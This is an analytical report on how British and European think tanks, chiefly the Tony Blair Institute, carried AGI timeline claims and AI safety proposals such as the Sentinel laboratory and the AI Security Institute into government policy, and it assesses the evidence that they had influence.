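# How UK and European think tanks carry AGI expectations to their governments

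## How claims about AGI dates reach British and European officials

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Several American companies are trying to build it, and their leaders have said for some years that it is close. If they are right, governments in London, Brussels and other European capitals have little time to prepare. Otherwise, those governments may spend money and write laws for an event that comes much later or never. Few officials can judge for themselves how close AGI is, because most frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) comes from companies outside their reach.

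Timeline claims, which are statements about when AGI or something comparable will arrive, often reach officials through think tanks. Think tanks are organisations outside government that research policy and try to persuade officials of their findings. They repeat a timeline claim, discount it, dispute it or turn it into a proposal.

### What the term covers

The definition above comes from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations. The word "most" in it has a large effect on the date because AI ability is uneven. The study describes a "jagged frontier", with models strong where clean, machine-readable data are plentiful, as in coding, and weaker on ambiguous problems or those that need experience. A system like this could overtake people at most tasks years before it overtakes them at all tasks, so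 two forecasters who agree about the technology can still name different years if they define AGI differently.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at Stanford in March 2024 that AGI might arrive within five years if it meant passing any test that people could set. On other definitions, he said, it could be much further off, since scientists still disagree about how the human mind works.

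In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) compares some rival definitions of AGI. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, defines it as a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, defines it as one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. A system might meet either definition without meeting the other. Salvaggio also discusses a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser. They first describe AGI as a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, only better, but later as one that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Buchanan's former role makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for the shift.

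Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, which is a higher bar than AGI. Company leaders often switch between the two terms, even though a date predicted for one does not apply to the other.

### What the company leaders have said

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from then would be late 2032, but the phrase is too vague to commit him to a date. In January 2025 he said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it.

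Amodei was more specific. In October 2024 he wrote that what he calls "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports second-hand that, at Davos in January 2025, he expected AI to outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years. That March, Anthropic gave the White House a written estimate of late 2026 or early 2027. This is the easiest of these claims to check, and the period it covers has now begun.

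Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, used to be the cautious one about AGI dates. The Chinese technology writer 程 (2026) recalls in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that Hassabis's standard answer was at least five to ten years. But Wilkins (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* that Hassabis said AGI would let people begin to settle the galaxy in 2030, which fits only the earliest part of that range.

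Hassabis's forecast has since shortened quickly. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reports that he expected AGI very likely within five years in April 2026, in three to five years in June, and in two to three years in October. Between June and October, the midpoint of his range moved from mid-2030 to spring 2029, more than a year closer. Kanchwala warns that other outlets report longer windows from early 2026, so the exact path is in dispute. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (ANI, 2026) reports that in August he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, and said that AGI was "close at hand".

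OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Fried (2026) quotes his closing words in her title, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

Within two months, one company's president placed AGI in the present and another's chair placed it in 2028 or 2029. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities and proposes what he calls the Einstein Test, which checks whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity. (程 gives an earlier cut-off and has the system reproduce Einstein's papers of 1905.) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray,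 fuzzy thing".

In an August interview, published by the Chinese portal 凤凰网 as *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), Altman said that in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly and had misjudged the speed. He said people had kept buying from the same firms and working in the same way, and that "all of us" had been too aggressive about timelines. By December, however, he was describing humanity as "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date.

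### Reasons to listen, and to discount

Executives are worth listening to because they see new models first. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety tests after deciding that the model's hacking ability might reach the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI's leaders therefore knew about that ability before the public could. European officials depend on companies to disclose such findings. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American government's review of the model was voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier AI, sees some models early, but by agreement with the companies.

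That head start probably covers only months, though. An executive who has seen an unreleased model can learn a good deal about next year but little about 2030, because forecasts that far out rest on extrapolating trends that outsiders can often study too. Nor can the executive learn from the model how fast offices and ministries will change their habits, which Altman says he misjudged. An official planning for job losses needs a forecast of how fast those habits will change at least as much as a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

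One reason to discount claims about AGI dates is financial. Salvaggio argues that investment in AI companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI, so each new model is presented as a step towards it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and describes "deep hype", which consists of promises of civilisational change too vague and distant to test now. Because nobody can test them, these promises keep attracting capital and political attention. Hype also creates the impression that those who hesitate will lose their chance. Ministers in middle-sized countries who worry about falling behind the United States and China are an obvious audience for that message.

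This is a theory about motives, and a forecast can serve its author's interests and still be correct. It also fits some claims better than others. Anthropic's window closes within months and Hassabis's by the end of 2029, and both will look foolish if their predictions fail. Brockman risked less. The arrival of AGI once had contractual consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but he told reporters that the term no longer triggered any and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which seems about right for OpenAI's September announcement.

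Self-interest is also a poor guide to what the same people want from governments, and accepting a short timeline settles very little about policy. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Yet Kanchwala cites a report that a week earlier he had warned a Dublin summit of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards.

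Officials who want a second opinion on AGI dates will find that it addresses a slightly different question, whether current methods will lead to AGI. Salvaggio relies on a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey gives no date, leaves room for new methods, and predates everything the companies released in 2026. Negele and colleagues combined expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models with a check on whether computing power, data or algorithms would run short. They estimated a plausible window of 2030 to 2040, "or potentially earlier".

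A range of dates can serve as a planning window, in which a government treats an event as possible without predicting when it will happen. Officials can plan around a decade-long window more easily than around an executive's remark on a podcast. But they sometimes rely on executives' remarks directly. The European Commission, for example, cited executives' statements to defend its president's 2025 claim that AI was about to approach human reasoning.

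### The organisations

| Organisation | Base | Founded | Main funders | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute for Global Change | London | 2016 | Private donations, above all from the Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison's foundation; fees from governments | Heads of government and ministers, in Britain and abroad |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London | About 2019 | Philanthropic grants, some from funders concerned with extreme risks | British officials who handle security and emergencies |
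| Ada Lovelace Institute | London | 2018 | Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust | Regulators, parliamentarians and officials in Britain and the EU |
| Policy Exchange | London | 2002 | Private donors, whom it does not routinely name | Ministers, advisers and MPs, with its closest ties on the centre-right |
| Chatham House | London | 1920 | Members, companies, governments and foundations | Diplomats and foreign ministries |
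| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | Early 2020s | Philanthropic grants | EU institutions and national governments |
| RAND Europe | Cambridge and Brussels | 1992 | Research contracts from governments, EU bodies and charities | The bodies that commission it, and policymakers generally |

Think tanks also have incentives. A donor with shares in a technology company may gain when governments buy AI quickly. A philanthropist who worries about extreme risks wants officials to take short timelines seriously, and an institute that studies the harms of AI already in use has reason to draw attention back to those harms. These incentives don't refute what think tanks publish, but readers should be able to see who funds a think tank alongside what it recommends.

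### Ways in

Published reports are the most visible channel. Anyone can check when a report came out, quote it and compare it with later policy. Think tanks usually want press coverage as well as official readers, which gives them a reason to include a striking date or a simple demand. Consultation replies are duller but often closer to the decision, because officials have already chosen the questions and need answers they can use. Parliamentary committees at Westminster publish the written evidence they accept, and the European Commission posts feedback on its proposals online. British departments more often publish a summary of the replies.

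Private briefings leave less of a public record. Every quarter, British departments list ministers' meetings with outside organisations and briefly state the purpose of each. The European Commission publishes similar lists for commissioners, their close advisers and senior officials. Neither record shows what anyone said, and a phone call to a junior official may not appear in either. Claims made at events are also hard to trace because many events are held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but forbids them to identify the speaker. An executive's forecast at a dinner can therefore end up in a minister's speech without attribution.

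Secondments work over a longer period. A department short of technical knowledge borrows a researcher for some months, and the researcher brings vocabulary, a reading list and contacts. Former ministers bring think tanks knowledge of government, such as which official is drafting a policy and when a decision is still open. British rules generally bar ministers from lobbying the government for two years after they leave office, but not from publishing reports or speaking in public. The Tony Blair Institute is the extreme case, since a former prime minister leads it.

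### Grading the evidence for influence

Think tanks like to claim credit for policy, and governments like to present policy as their own. Four steps of evidence help to sort the claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. **The proposal came first.** The think tank published the idea before the government adopted it.
2. **The wording matches.** The official text shares an unusual phrase, number or design with the proposal. Common terms such as "AI safety" do not count.
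3. **Staff moved between the two.** Someone who worked on the proposal joined the team that made the policy, or an official moved the other way beforehand.
4. **An official document names the source.** A white paper, strategy or impact assessment cites the think tank on the point in question.

Suppose thirty organisations answer a consultation on AI and each makes twenty recommendations, giving officials 600 proposals, many of them overlapping. The government then announces a new testing laboratory, and four of the organisations truthfully say that they had already called for one. With so many proposals, somebody would almost certainly have suggested a laboratory even if ministers had decided on it before the consultation opened. An earlier recommendation is about as likely without influence as with it, so it is very weak evidence that any of the four influenced the decision.

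The higher steps are stronger evidence because they are less likely to be coincidences, but none is conclusive. Matching words may come from a third text that both sides read, such as a company's blog post. A department may hire a researcher because it already agrees with them. Even a citation shows only that officials knew the work and were willing to say so. They may have added it to support a decision they had already made.

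The scale also favours organisations that work in public. A private briefing that changed a minister's mind could leave only a line in a quarterly list, and would score lower than a footnote that had no effect. A low score therefore means only that the evidence of influence is weak.

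## The Tony Blair Institute's 2023 plan for a national AI safety laboratory

*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), the Tony Blair Institute's plan for reorganising the British state around AI, proposed a public laboratory to test the most capable AI models. The institute published the plan on 13 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, and the British government announced such a laboratory less than five months later. Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth wrote the text. Tony Blair signed it with William Hague, a former Conservative leader who later wrote the foreword to Policy Exchange's report on superintelligence.

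The proposal came before the policy, which meets the weakest test of influence. But ministers had begun much of the plan before the paper came out, and some of the rest never happened.

### What the paper took from industry

Even leaving donors aside, the industry's influence on the text is clear. Blair and Hague wrote that expertise in cutting-edge AI was "largely to be found within frontier tech companies". They said government advisers had missed both the transformer (the neural-network design behind modern language models) and its use in those models until ChatGPT made headlines. People in industry had predicted some of these advances and privately warned of major risks. Blair and Hague therefore wanted ministers to dissolve the AI Council, a panel of outside experts, and prioritise "meaningful input from leading global tech companies".

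The plan also cites Sam Altman's complaint, sourced to a YouTube video, that many people were highly dismissive of progress on AGI. Altman was describing a general attitude, so the remark is weak evidence about what British advisers knew.

Better evidence comes from the council. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note by a subgroup of the council, records that the council sent ministers a memo on large language models in December 2022. ChatGPT had come out on 30 November, so the memo shows that advisers reacted within weeks, though it doesn't refute the charge that they were reacting to the headlines.

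Blair and Hague thanked eighteen people for their help, eight of them from technology companies or an investment firm. Three worked at DeepMind and none at OpenAI or Anthropic. The other ten included academics and staff of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. One of the eight, Marc Warner, ran Faculty, a British AI company. He also sat on the AI Council, which the paper proposed to dissolve, and had helped lead the council's work on language models. Because so few people moved among the same organisations, it is hard to tell who gave an idea to whom.

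### Where it parted from the companies

Blair and Hague were more careful about dates than the executives. They described AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, a stricter definition than one requiring only "most" tasks, and they gave no year for it. They thought nobody could predict AI's progress precisely, and they warned ministers against "becoming absorbed by point predictions". They wanted officials to rehearse several possible futures instead, through wargames and scenario planning, an exercise the government later took up. They also acknowledged that large language models might not lead to AGI, or might need fundamental advances in algorithms first.

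The Tony Blair Institute did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. It argued that competition makes companies give safety a lower priority, and that a firm in control of advanced AI could become more powerful than the state. It wanted developers to report very large training runs and cloud providers to check the identity of their biggest customers. It also suggested that governments discuss international bans on highly capable agents (AI systems that act on their own), since these might prove too dangerous to develop.

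Eighteen months later, Blair and Hague (2025) had changed their tone. In *The New AI Action Plan Offers the UK a Way*, they quoted Altman's forecast that agents might "join the workforce" that year to argue that Britain should hurry.

The 2023 paper proposed, somewhat awkwardly, to make government less dependent on AI companies by hiring from them. One recommendation was a "tour-of-duty" scheme in which industry experts would spend a year in government. Blair and Hague saw that these experts might go easy on their old employers and proposed a code of conduct, but insisted that it must not be onerous. They reasoned that hardly anyone else in Britain knew how to build AI models, and that the government would need years to train its own experts.

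Much of the paper's caution did not reach the public. Macon-Cooney, the lead author, told reporters that "we're racing against time". The Independent's *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI* included that line but none of the paper's doubts about language models.

### The compute projection

Blair and Hague based their case for urgency mainly on compute. They assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every six months. At that rate it would double twenty times in ten years, which is why they said that models in a decade would use a million times more compute.

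They added that this pace was "unlikely to fully hold" and turned to Moore's Law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles about every two years. Even at this slower rate, chip power would double five times in ten years, making the same model 32 times cheaper to train. The million-fold figure measures growth in how much compute developers use, so the two figures are not low and high estimates of the same thing.

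The faster pace of compute growth could hardly last, because training would become too expensive. If developers use 2²⁰ times as much compute after ten years and each unit costs 2⁵ times less, spending on a single training run must rise by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. Blair and Hague put the cost of a leading run at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even starting from $100 million, a run would then cost about $3.3 trillion, roughly what the British economy produces in a year.

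Their own example also points to slower growth. GPT-4, they wrote, used about 200 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An increase of 200 times is between seven and eight doublings. They dated GPT-4's training to 2022, about six years after AlphaGo's victory, which works out at one doubling every nine or ten months. Two systems don't make a trend, but the ten-year result changes enormously with the doubling time:

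| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 1,048,576 times |
| 10 months | 12 | 4,096 times |
| 24 months | 5 | 32 times |

To predict a date for AGI from these figures, a forecaster would also need to know how much compute AGI requires and whether a lack of compute is what is holding it back. Blair and Hague concluded, more modestly, that governments should plan for continued rapid growth even without knowing its exact path. Growth of 4,000 times in a decade would support that conclusion nearly as well as growth of a million times.

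### Sentinel

The proposed laboratory was provisionally named Sentinel. Its scientists would test advanced models, look for ways to understand and control them, and fund research into types of AI that are easier to interpret than language models. They were to study the most advanced AI without making it more capable, unless safety improved too. Blair and Hague compared the laboratory loosely to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and wanted other countries to join. Within five years it was to form the core of an international regulator, similar to the agency that inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations.

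The most original part of the design was combining research and regulation in one institution. Regulators usually write rules for things that engineers understand. Developers of large models keep discovering abilities they did not plan, so Blair and Hague argued that nobody could yet write good fixed rules for these models. The people running the tests would have to advise the regulator as they learned. Companies would at first share their models' code and details voluntarily, and the law might later require this if enough countries agreed.

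The Tony Blair Institute set conditions for Sentinel, its proposed laboratory, and called them red lines. Sentinel would need enough money to work at the cutting edge, with DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference. It would also need the freedom to hire and spend outside normal civil-service rules, tight information security, and a technical expert in charge, such as the head of a leading company laboratory. The institute thought it better for the government to fund no laboratory at all than one that would not matter globally.

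Sentinel's staff would also have made forecasts. They might assess when superintelligent capabilities had become likely to arrive within two years, and then help to coordinate a slowdown. Blair and Hague wanted somebody in public service who could tell when superintelligence was that close, but they did not claim that it already was.

This question is easier to answer than "in what year will superintelligence arrive?" The scientists could answer it yes or no every few months, using tests of current models as well as long-range trends. But they would need an agreed threshold for superintelligence, which the paper does not define. They would also need to see unreleased models and research plans, because a two-year warning based only on released products would probably come late.

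The slowdown is harder still, and Blair and Hague do not explain who would order it, how long it would last or why a company in the lead would comply. They hoped to draw China into a loose agreement on principles, without legal force. Two years is not long to negotiate anything stronger, especially if some governments suspect a false alarm. Hassabis now expects AGI so soon that scientists with Sentinel's brief would already have to say how close they thought superintelligence was.

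### What ministers had already decided

The dates matter here because so many decisions fell within a few months of each other.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, about £900 million for compute, and a review of the AI Council's role |
| April 2023 | A subgroup of the AI Council asks for a "proving ground" to test models |
| 24 April 2023 | The taskforce receives its first £100 million and a reporting line to the prime minister |
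| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis meet Prime Minister Rishi Sunak |
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak announces that their companies will give the government early or priority access to models |
| **13 June 2023** | **Blair and Hague publish their paper** |
| 18 June 2023 | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
| 21 June 2023 | The AI Council meets for the last time |
| November 2023 | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |

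Blair and Hague recommended that the head of the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. Seven weeks earlier, the UK government had already promised in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, that the taskforce would answer to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so the paper cannot have created the reporting line. Ministers kept this joint arrangement when they appointed Hogarth, a technology investor.

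The plan may have helped to protect the government's new AI unit. In *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a member of the paper's team warned that Britain risked going backwards if the main AI bodies did not report directly to the prime minister. New British government units often lose their special status as departments take back their responsibilities. Public backing from two senior politicians of different parties could make that harder, though the timeline would not show this kind of help.

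The taskforce's purpose changed. In April ministers wanted it to build national capability in AI, spread its use and start pilots in public services, all with safety built in. The UK government's later announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research first. It came five days after the paper, which had asked for something similar, but Sunak seems to have changed his mind before the paper came out.

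TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the three executives expected to talk mostly about opportunities at the May meeting. Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks, and got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the later institute to this meeting. Sunak recalled the executives telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and said that "the pace of development was surprising even to them."

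The companies took the claim that probably mattered most directly to the prime minister, without going through a think tank. The claim was about speed and included no date. The New York Times may give the meeting slightly too much credit, since the taskforce already existed, but the meeting gave the taskforce's staff something to test.

### The AI Council and the Turing Institute

The UK government may already have been planning to change the AI Council, though Blair and Hague appeared to get their way on it within days. The minutes of the council's last meeting show a senior official presenting plans for a looser pool of expert advisers (AI Council, 2023). In July the government explained in *AI Council* (2023) that members' terms, which could last up to three years, were ending, and referred back to the promise in March to review the council's role.

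Officials are unlikely to have designed the new arrangement in the eight days after the paper. They could have seen a draft, and the council's April note still offered help with the taskforce, which suggests the council did not regard closure as settled. But expiring terms and a review already promised are enough to explain what happened. The replacement also differed from the one Blair and Hague had in mind, which put the big technology companies first. Ministers instead invited the outgoing members, including a DeepMind executive, to join the new pool.

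Blair and Hague's advice on the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had the clearest result, because the government did the opposite. They said the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge", and that its recent AI strategy had little or nothing on AGI or language models. They wanted to close its AI work and spend the money on Sentinel, leaving the institute to concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models of physical objects and systems.

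As evidence, the plan cited Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal that had done first-rate research on a relatively small budget. One analysis ranked Mila 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers. The plan acknowledged that such rankings have significant limitations, and it gave no equivalent figure for the Alan Turing Institute.

The Turing's defenders can fairly reply that it had a different job. The Alan Turing Institute's strategy, *Turing 2.0* (March 2023), sets out to advance data science and AI research "to change the world for the better". Its researchers worked on subjects including health and the environment, and they did not have the budget of a company that trains frontier models. They also did policy work that a technical laboratory might neglect. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits the Turing's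 experts with contributing to the Council of Europe's work on AI and human rights, which included a method for assessing the impact of AI systems.

An official review of the Alan Turing Institute was mixed. *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from UKRI, the public body that funds British research, reports that the reviewers recommended five more years of funding. The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, said the decision gave it a basis for longer-term planning. The reviewers also found that the institute's governance hindered its national role. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* mentioned the Blair–Hague criticism when it covered their findings, so the paper had at least become part of the debate about the institute.

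UKRI agreed a £100 million package in 2024, and ministers left the Turing's AI work in place. In 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, put the Turing under pressure again because he wanted more work on defence and national security. Innes and the Turing's chair agreed to provide it. In The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty*, a spokesperson said the Turing was closing or spinning out projects outside its new priorities and would keep to science that industry or individual universities "cannot or would not" do.

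Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported that Innes announced her departure that September. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'* describes the findings of a further UKRI review. Blair and Hague were right that the Turing had serious problems. But the later upheaval is poor evidence that anyone followed their advice, because Kyle wanted to direct the institute's AI work towards defence, while Blair and Hague had wanted to end that work.

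### Compute spending

Blair and Hague noted that Britain had 1.3% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. They wanted researchers to have 30,000 specialised AI chips instead of the planned 3,000, and an exascale computer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, within a year instead of by 2026. They envisaged spending on the scale of HS2, a high-speed railway. Verdict quotes Hague wondering whether people would one day question spending £100 billion on a railway and £1 billion on a supercomputer.

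The government had already committed its £900 million in March, so the paper did not prompt that spending, and the proposed speed-up did not happen. The new Labour government cancelled the exascale machine in August 2024, then revived the project in June 2025. Between those two decisions, Blair and Hague complained in their 2025 article that the election and tight budgets had slowed progress.

Blair and Hague had more hope for the AI action plan that Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote for the government in January 2025. It called for a 20-fold increase in the capacity of the national AI research resource, and they welcomed "many of the kinds of measures that we have been advocating". However, Clifford had been advising ministers on the taskforce since April 2023 and could have learned that British researchers were short of chips without their paper. His proposed increase was also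 modest compared with their projection that the largest training runs would double in size every six months, which implies 20-fold growth in little more than two years.

### From Sentinel to the AI Security Institute

The AI Safety Institute is the closest Britain has come to building Sentinel. Its researchers test how useful frontier models would be for cyberattacks and for making biological or chemical weapons. Many of them came from the companies whose models they test. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported in September 2023 that the Foundation Model Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Two months later Sunak turned it into the institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the taskforce as the first state body devoted to the safety of advanced AI.

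It is hard to tell how much of this goes back to Blair and Hague. They published before the government set up its institute, but the AI Council's subgroup had asked for rigorous testing of models two months before their paper. Shared wording is also weak evidence. The New York Times found staff at the institute describing their work as a "tour of duty", the phrase in the 2023 paper, but Blair and Hague had said they took the idea from the United States, and staff could have done the same. Neither the announcement of Hogarth's appointment nor the notice about the AI Council mentions Blair and Hague's paper. In 2025 they credited the institute to Sunak.

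The paper could still have influenced decisions that ministers had not yet made in June 2023, such as turning a temporary taskforce into a lasting institution and asking companies for their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that let anyone who has them run it. The paper had suggested that companies hand over their code, and TIME reports that the government asked for the weights in the weeks after Sunak's announcement, soon after the paper came out. But a scientist who has to test a model would probably ask for full access without prompting.

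The companies refused to share their models' weights, because weights are their most valuable property and other governments might have demanded them next. Officials found that they could do most of their tests through an ordinary chat interface and dropped the request. The two sides then agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and the testers would enter no classified information. For example, a tester could find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus by asking about a harmless one that required the same skills.

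This episode exposed a weakness in the Sentinel plan. Blair and Hague expected a strong public laboratory to deal with the companies as an equal, but its scientists would have depended on those companies for access to the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that it is hard to avoid wanting good relations with the companies "if you're in a purely voluntary regime". He also said that the institute's tests can find dangers but cannot rule them out.

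Blair and Hague may have overestimated how much money a national laboratory needed. The New York Times puts the government's total backing for the AI Security Institute at £360 million, far below a budget of £1 billion a year, and its staff at about 100. By the 2023 paper's rule, an institute with this funding was perhaps not worth setting up. Yet in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and its researchers have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. DeepMind's budget was a poor guide to what a testing laboratory needed, because building a frontier model costs far more than testing one.

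The AI Security Institute does not meet the condition about leadership either. It lists as its director Henry de Zoete, an investor and founder who previously advised the prime minister on AI. Scientists run the research below him. Other countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore, have set up their own institutes instead of joining the common laboratory Blair and Hague had hoped for.

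Ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which Meyer (2025) treated as a retreat from safety in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. By then, its researchers had begun work on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would signal severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation. This is the closest thing to Sentinel's two-year warning, although the warning would also require estimating what later models will do. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but in May 2026 the institute still had no regulatory power to act on either a threshold or a warning.

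## The Tony Blair Institute's later case for fast adoption, and its funding

The Tony Blair Institute began to change its emphasis before the government opened its AI Safety Institute. In October 2023, four months after proposing the safety laboratory it called Sentinel, it published a commentary about opportunity ahead of Rishi Sunak's summit on AI risk. *As the UK's AI Safety Summit Approaches* (2023) offered leaders a choice: "move early and lead this revolution, or let the moment pass?"

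The institute kept working on regulation. After Labour won the July 2024 election, it brought companies, academics and civil-society groups together to write a position paper on a future AI law. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* called for well-resourced regulators and advised ministers not to put everything into the first bill. But from 2024 the institute's main message was that governments should quickly adopt AI throughout the state.

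### The 2024 plan

The Tony Blair Institute published *Governing in the Age of AI* in May 2024, two days before Sunak called the election. The institute wrote it with Marc Warner's company, Faculty, which sells AI systems to public bodies. One of the successes in the paper is a forecasting tool that Faculty built for the health service during the pandemic. The paper's plan would have created a lot of work for companies like Faculty.

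Blair and Warner wanted an "AI Mission Control" in Downing Street, reporting to the prime minister, and a Treasury minister in charge of digital reform. Under their plan, by 2030 every citizen could have a digital assistant for dealing with government, and every official could have a team of AI "co-workers". The AI Safety Institute would have a small role, advising on how to buy AI tools.

Their foreword contains the plan's main claim about pace: "This is the least able AI will ever be." They expected AI's abilities, and the savings from it, to "accelerate dramatically", but the plan did not depend on that. They estimated that the government could save up to £40 billion a year with existing technology, and called investment in AI mostly "low-risk, high-reward".

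Labour did bring the government's main digital units together that July, but in the technology department and not in Downing Street.

### Two estimates of about £40 billion

The institute based its May figure on an internal analysis by the government's Central Digital and Data Office, quoted by the National Audit Office. That analysis found that AI could take over about a third of routine tasks, a gain worth some £58 billion a year. The institute assumed that the gains would grow between 2025 and 2029, and calculated a total of £199 billion over five years, or £40 billion a year. It described this as the gain after costs, but subtracting its own cost estimate of £9.2 billion from the five-year total leaves about £38 billion a year.

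Seven weeks later the Tony Blair Institute published a second estimate, using a different method. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) estimated that AI could save a fifth of public employees' time. The institute then excluded 2.3 million workers in professions short of staff, such as doctors, nurses and science teachers, because they would use the time to work less unpaid overtime. That reduced the saving to about a sixth of the £240 billion wage bill, or £41 billion a year, which fell to £37 billion after running costs.

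The two results look like independent confirmation of each other, but the first is an average for the next five years and the second is what the government might save once it had finished introducing AI, after about two parliamentary terms. Over the same five years they are far apart:

| | May 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full yearly gain, before costs | £58 billion | £41 billion |
| Gain in the first five years | £199 billion | About £35 billion |
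| Costs in the first five years | £9.2 billion | About £20 billion |
| Net gain in the first five years | About £190 billion | £15 billion |

(The July gain and cost follow from the institute's net figure, its ratio of benefits to costs and its yearly cost estimate.)

The July estimate is lower partly because it counts only savings on wages. Most of the rest of the gap comes from assumptions about how quickly the government adopts AI. In May the institute assumed that the government would gain more than three years' worth of the full annual benefit within five years. In July it assumed less than one year's worth over the same period, and still called the timetable ambitious. *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024) reported the July figures, a saving of £10 billion a year by the end of the parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next. It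 also reported that the savings would involve the loss of about 1.15 million jobs.

### How GPT-4 rated the tasks

A language model rated the tasks for the July estimate. The institute had described this method in the paper, and 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* reported it the day after Blair presented the results.

Its researchers started with O*NET, an American database that lists what people do in nearly 1,000 occupations. They asked GPT-4 to sort each of the database's 19,281 tasks by features that affect whether AI can do it, according to PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024). They put the answers into a second prompt, along with an initial assessment of whether AI could do the task. GPT-4 then chose a type of AI tool and estimated how much time it would save and whether it was worth the cost. The researchers used British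 survey data to turn these ratings into a figure for the public workforce.

The linguist Emily Bender told 404 Media that the institute "might as well be shaking at Magic 8 ball". The institute told PC Gamer in reply that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It had refined its instructions on about 200 tasks by comparing GPT-4's answers with expert assessments and published experiments, then used those instructions for the remaining tasks. The institute described this as training a version of ChatGPT, but by its own account it only improved its prompts. Blair had told the launch conference that such figures had "no definitive precision".

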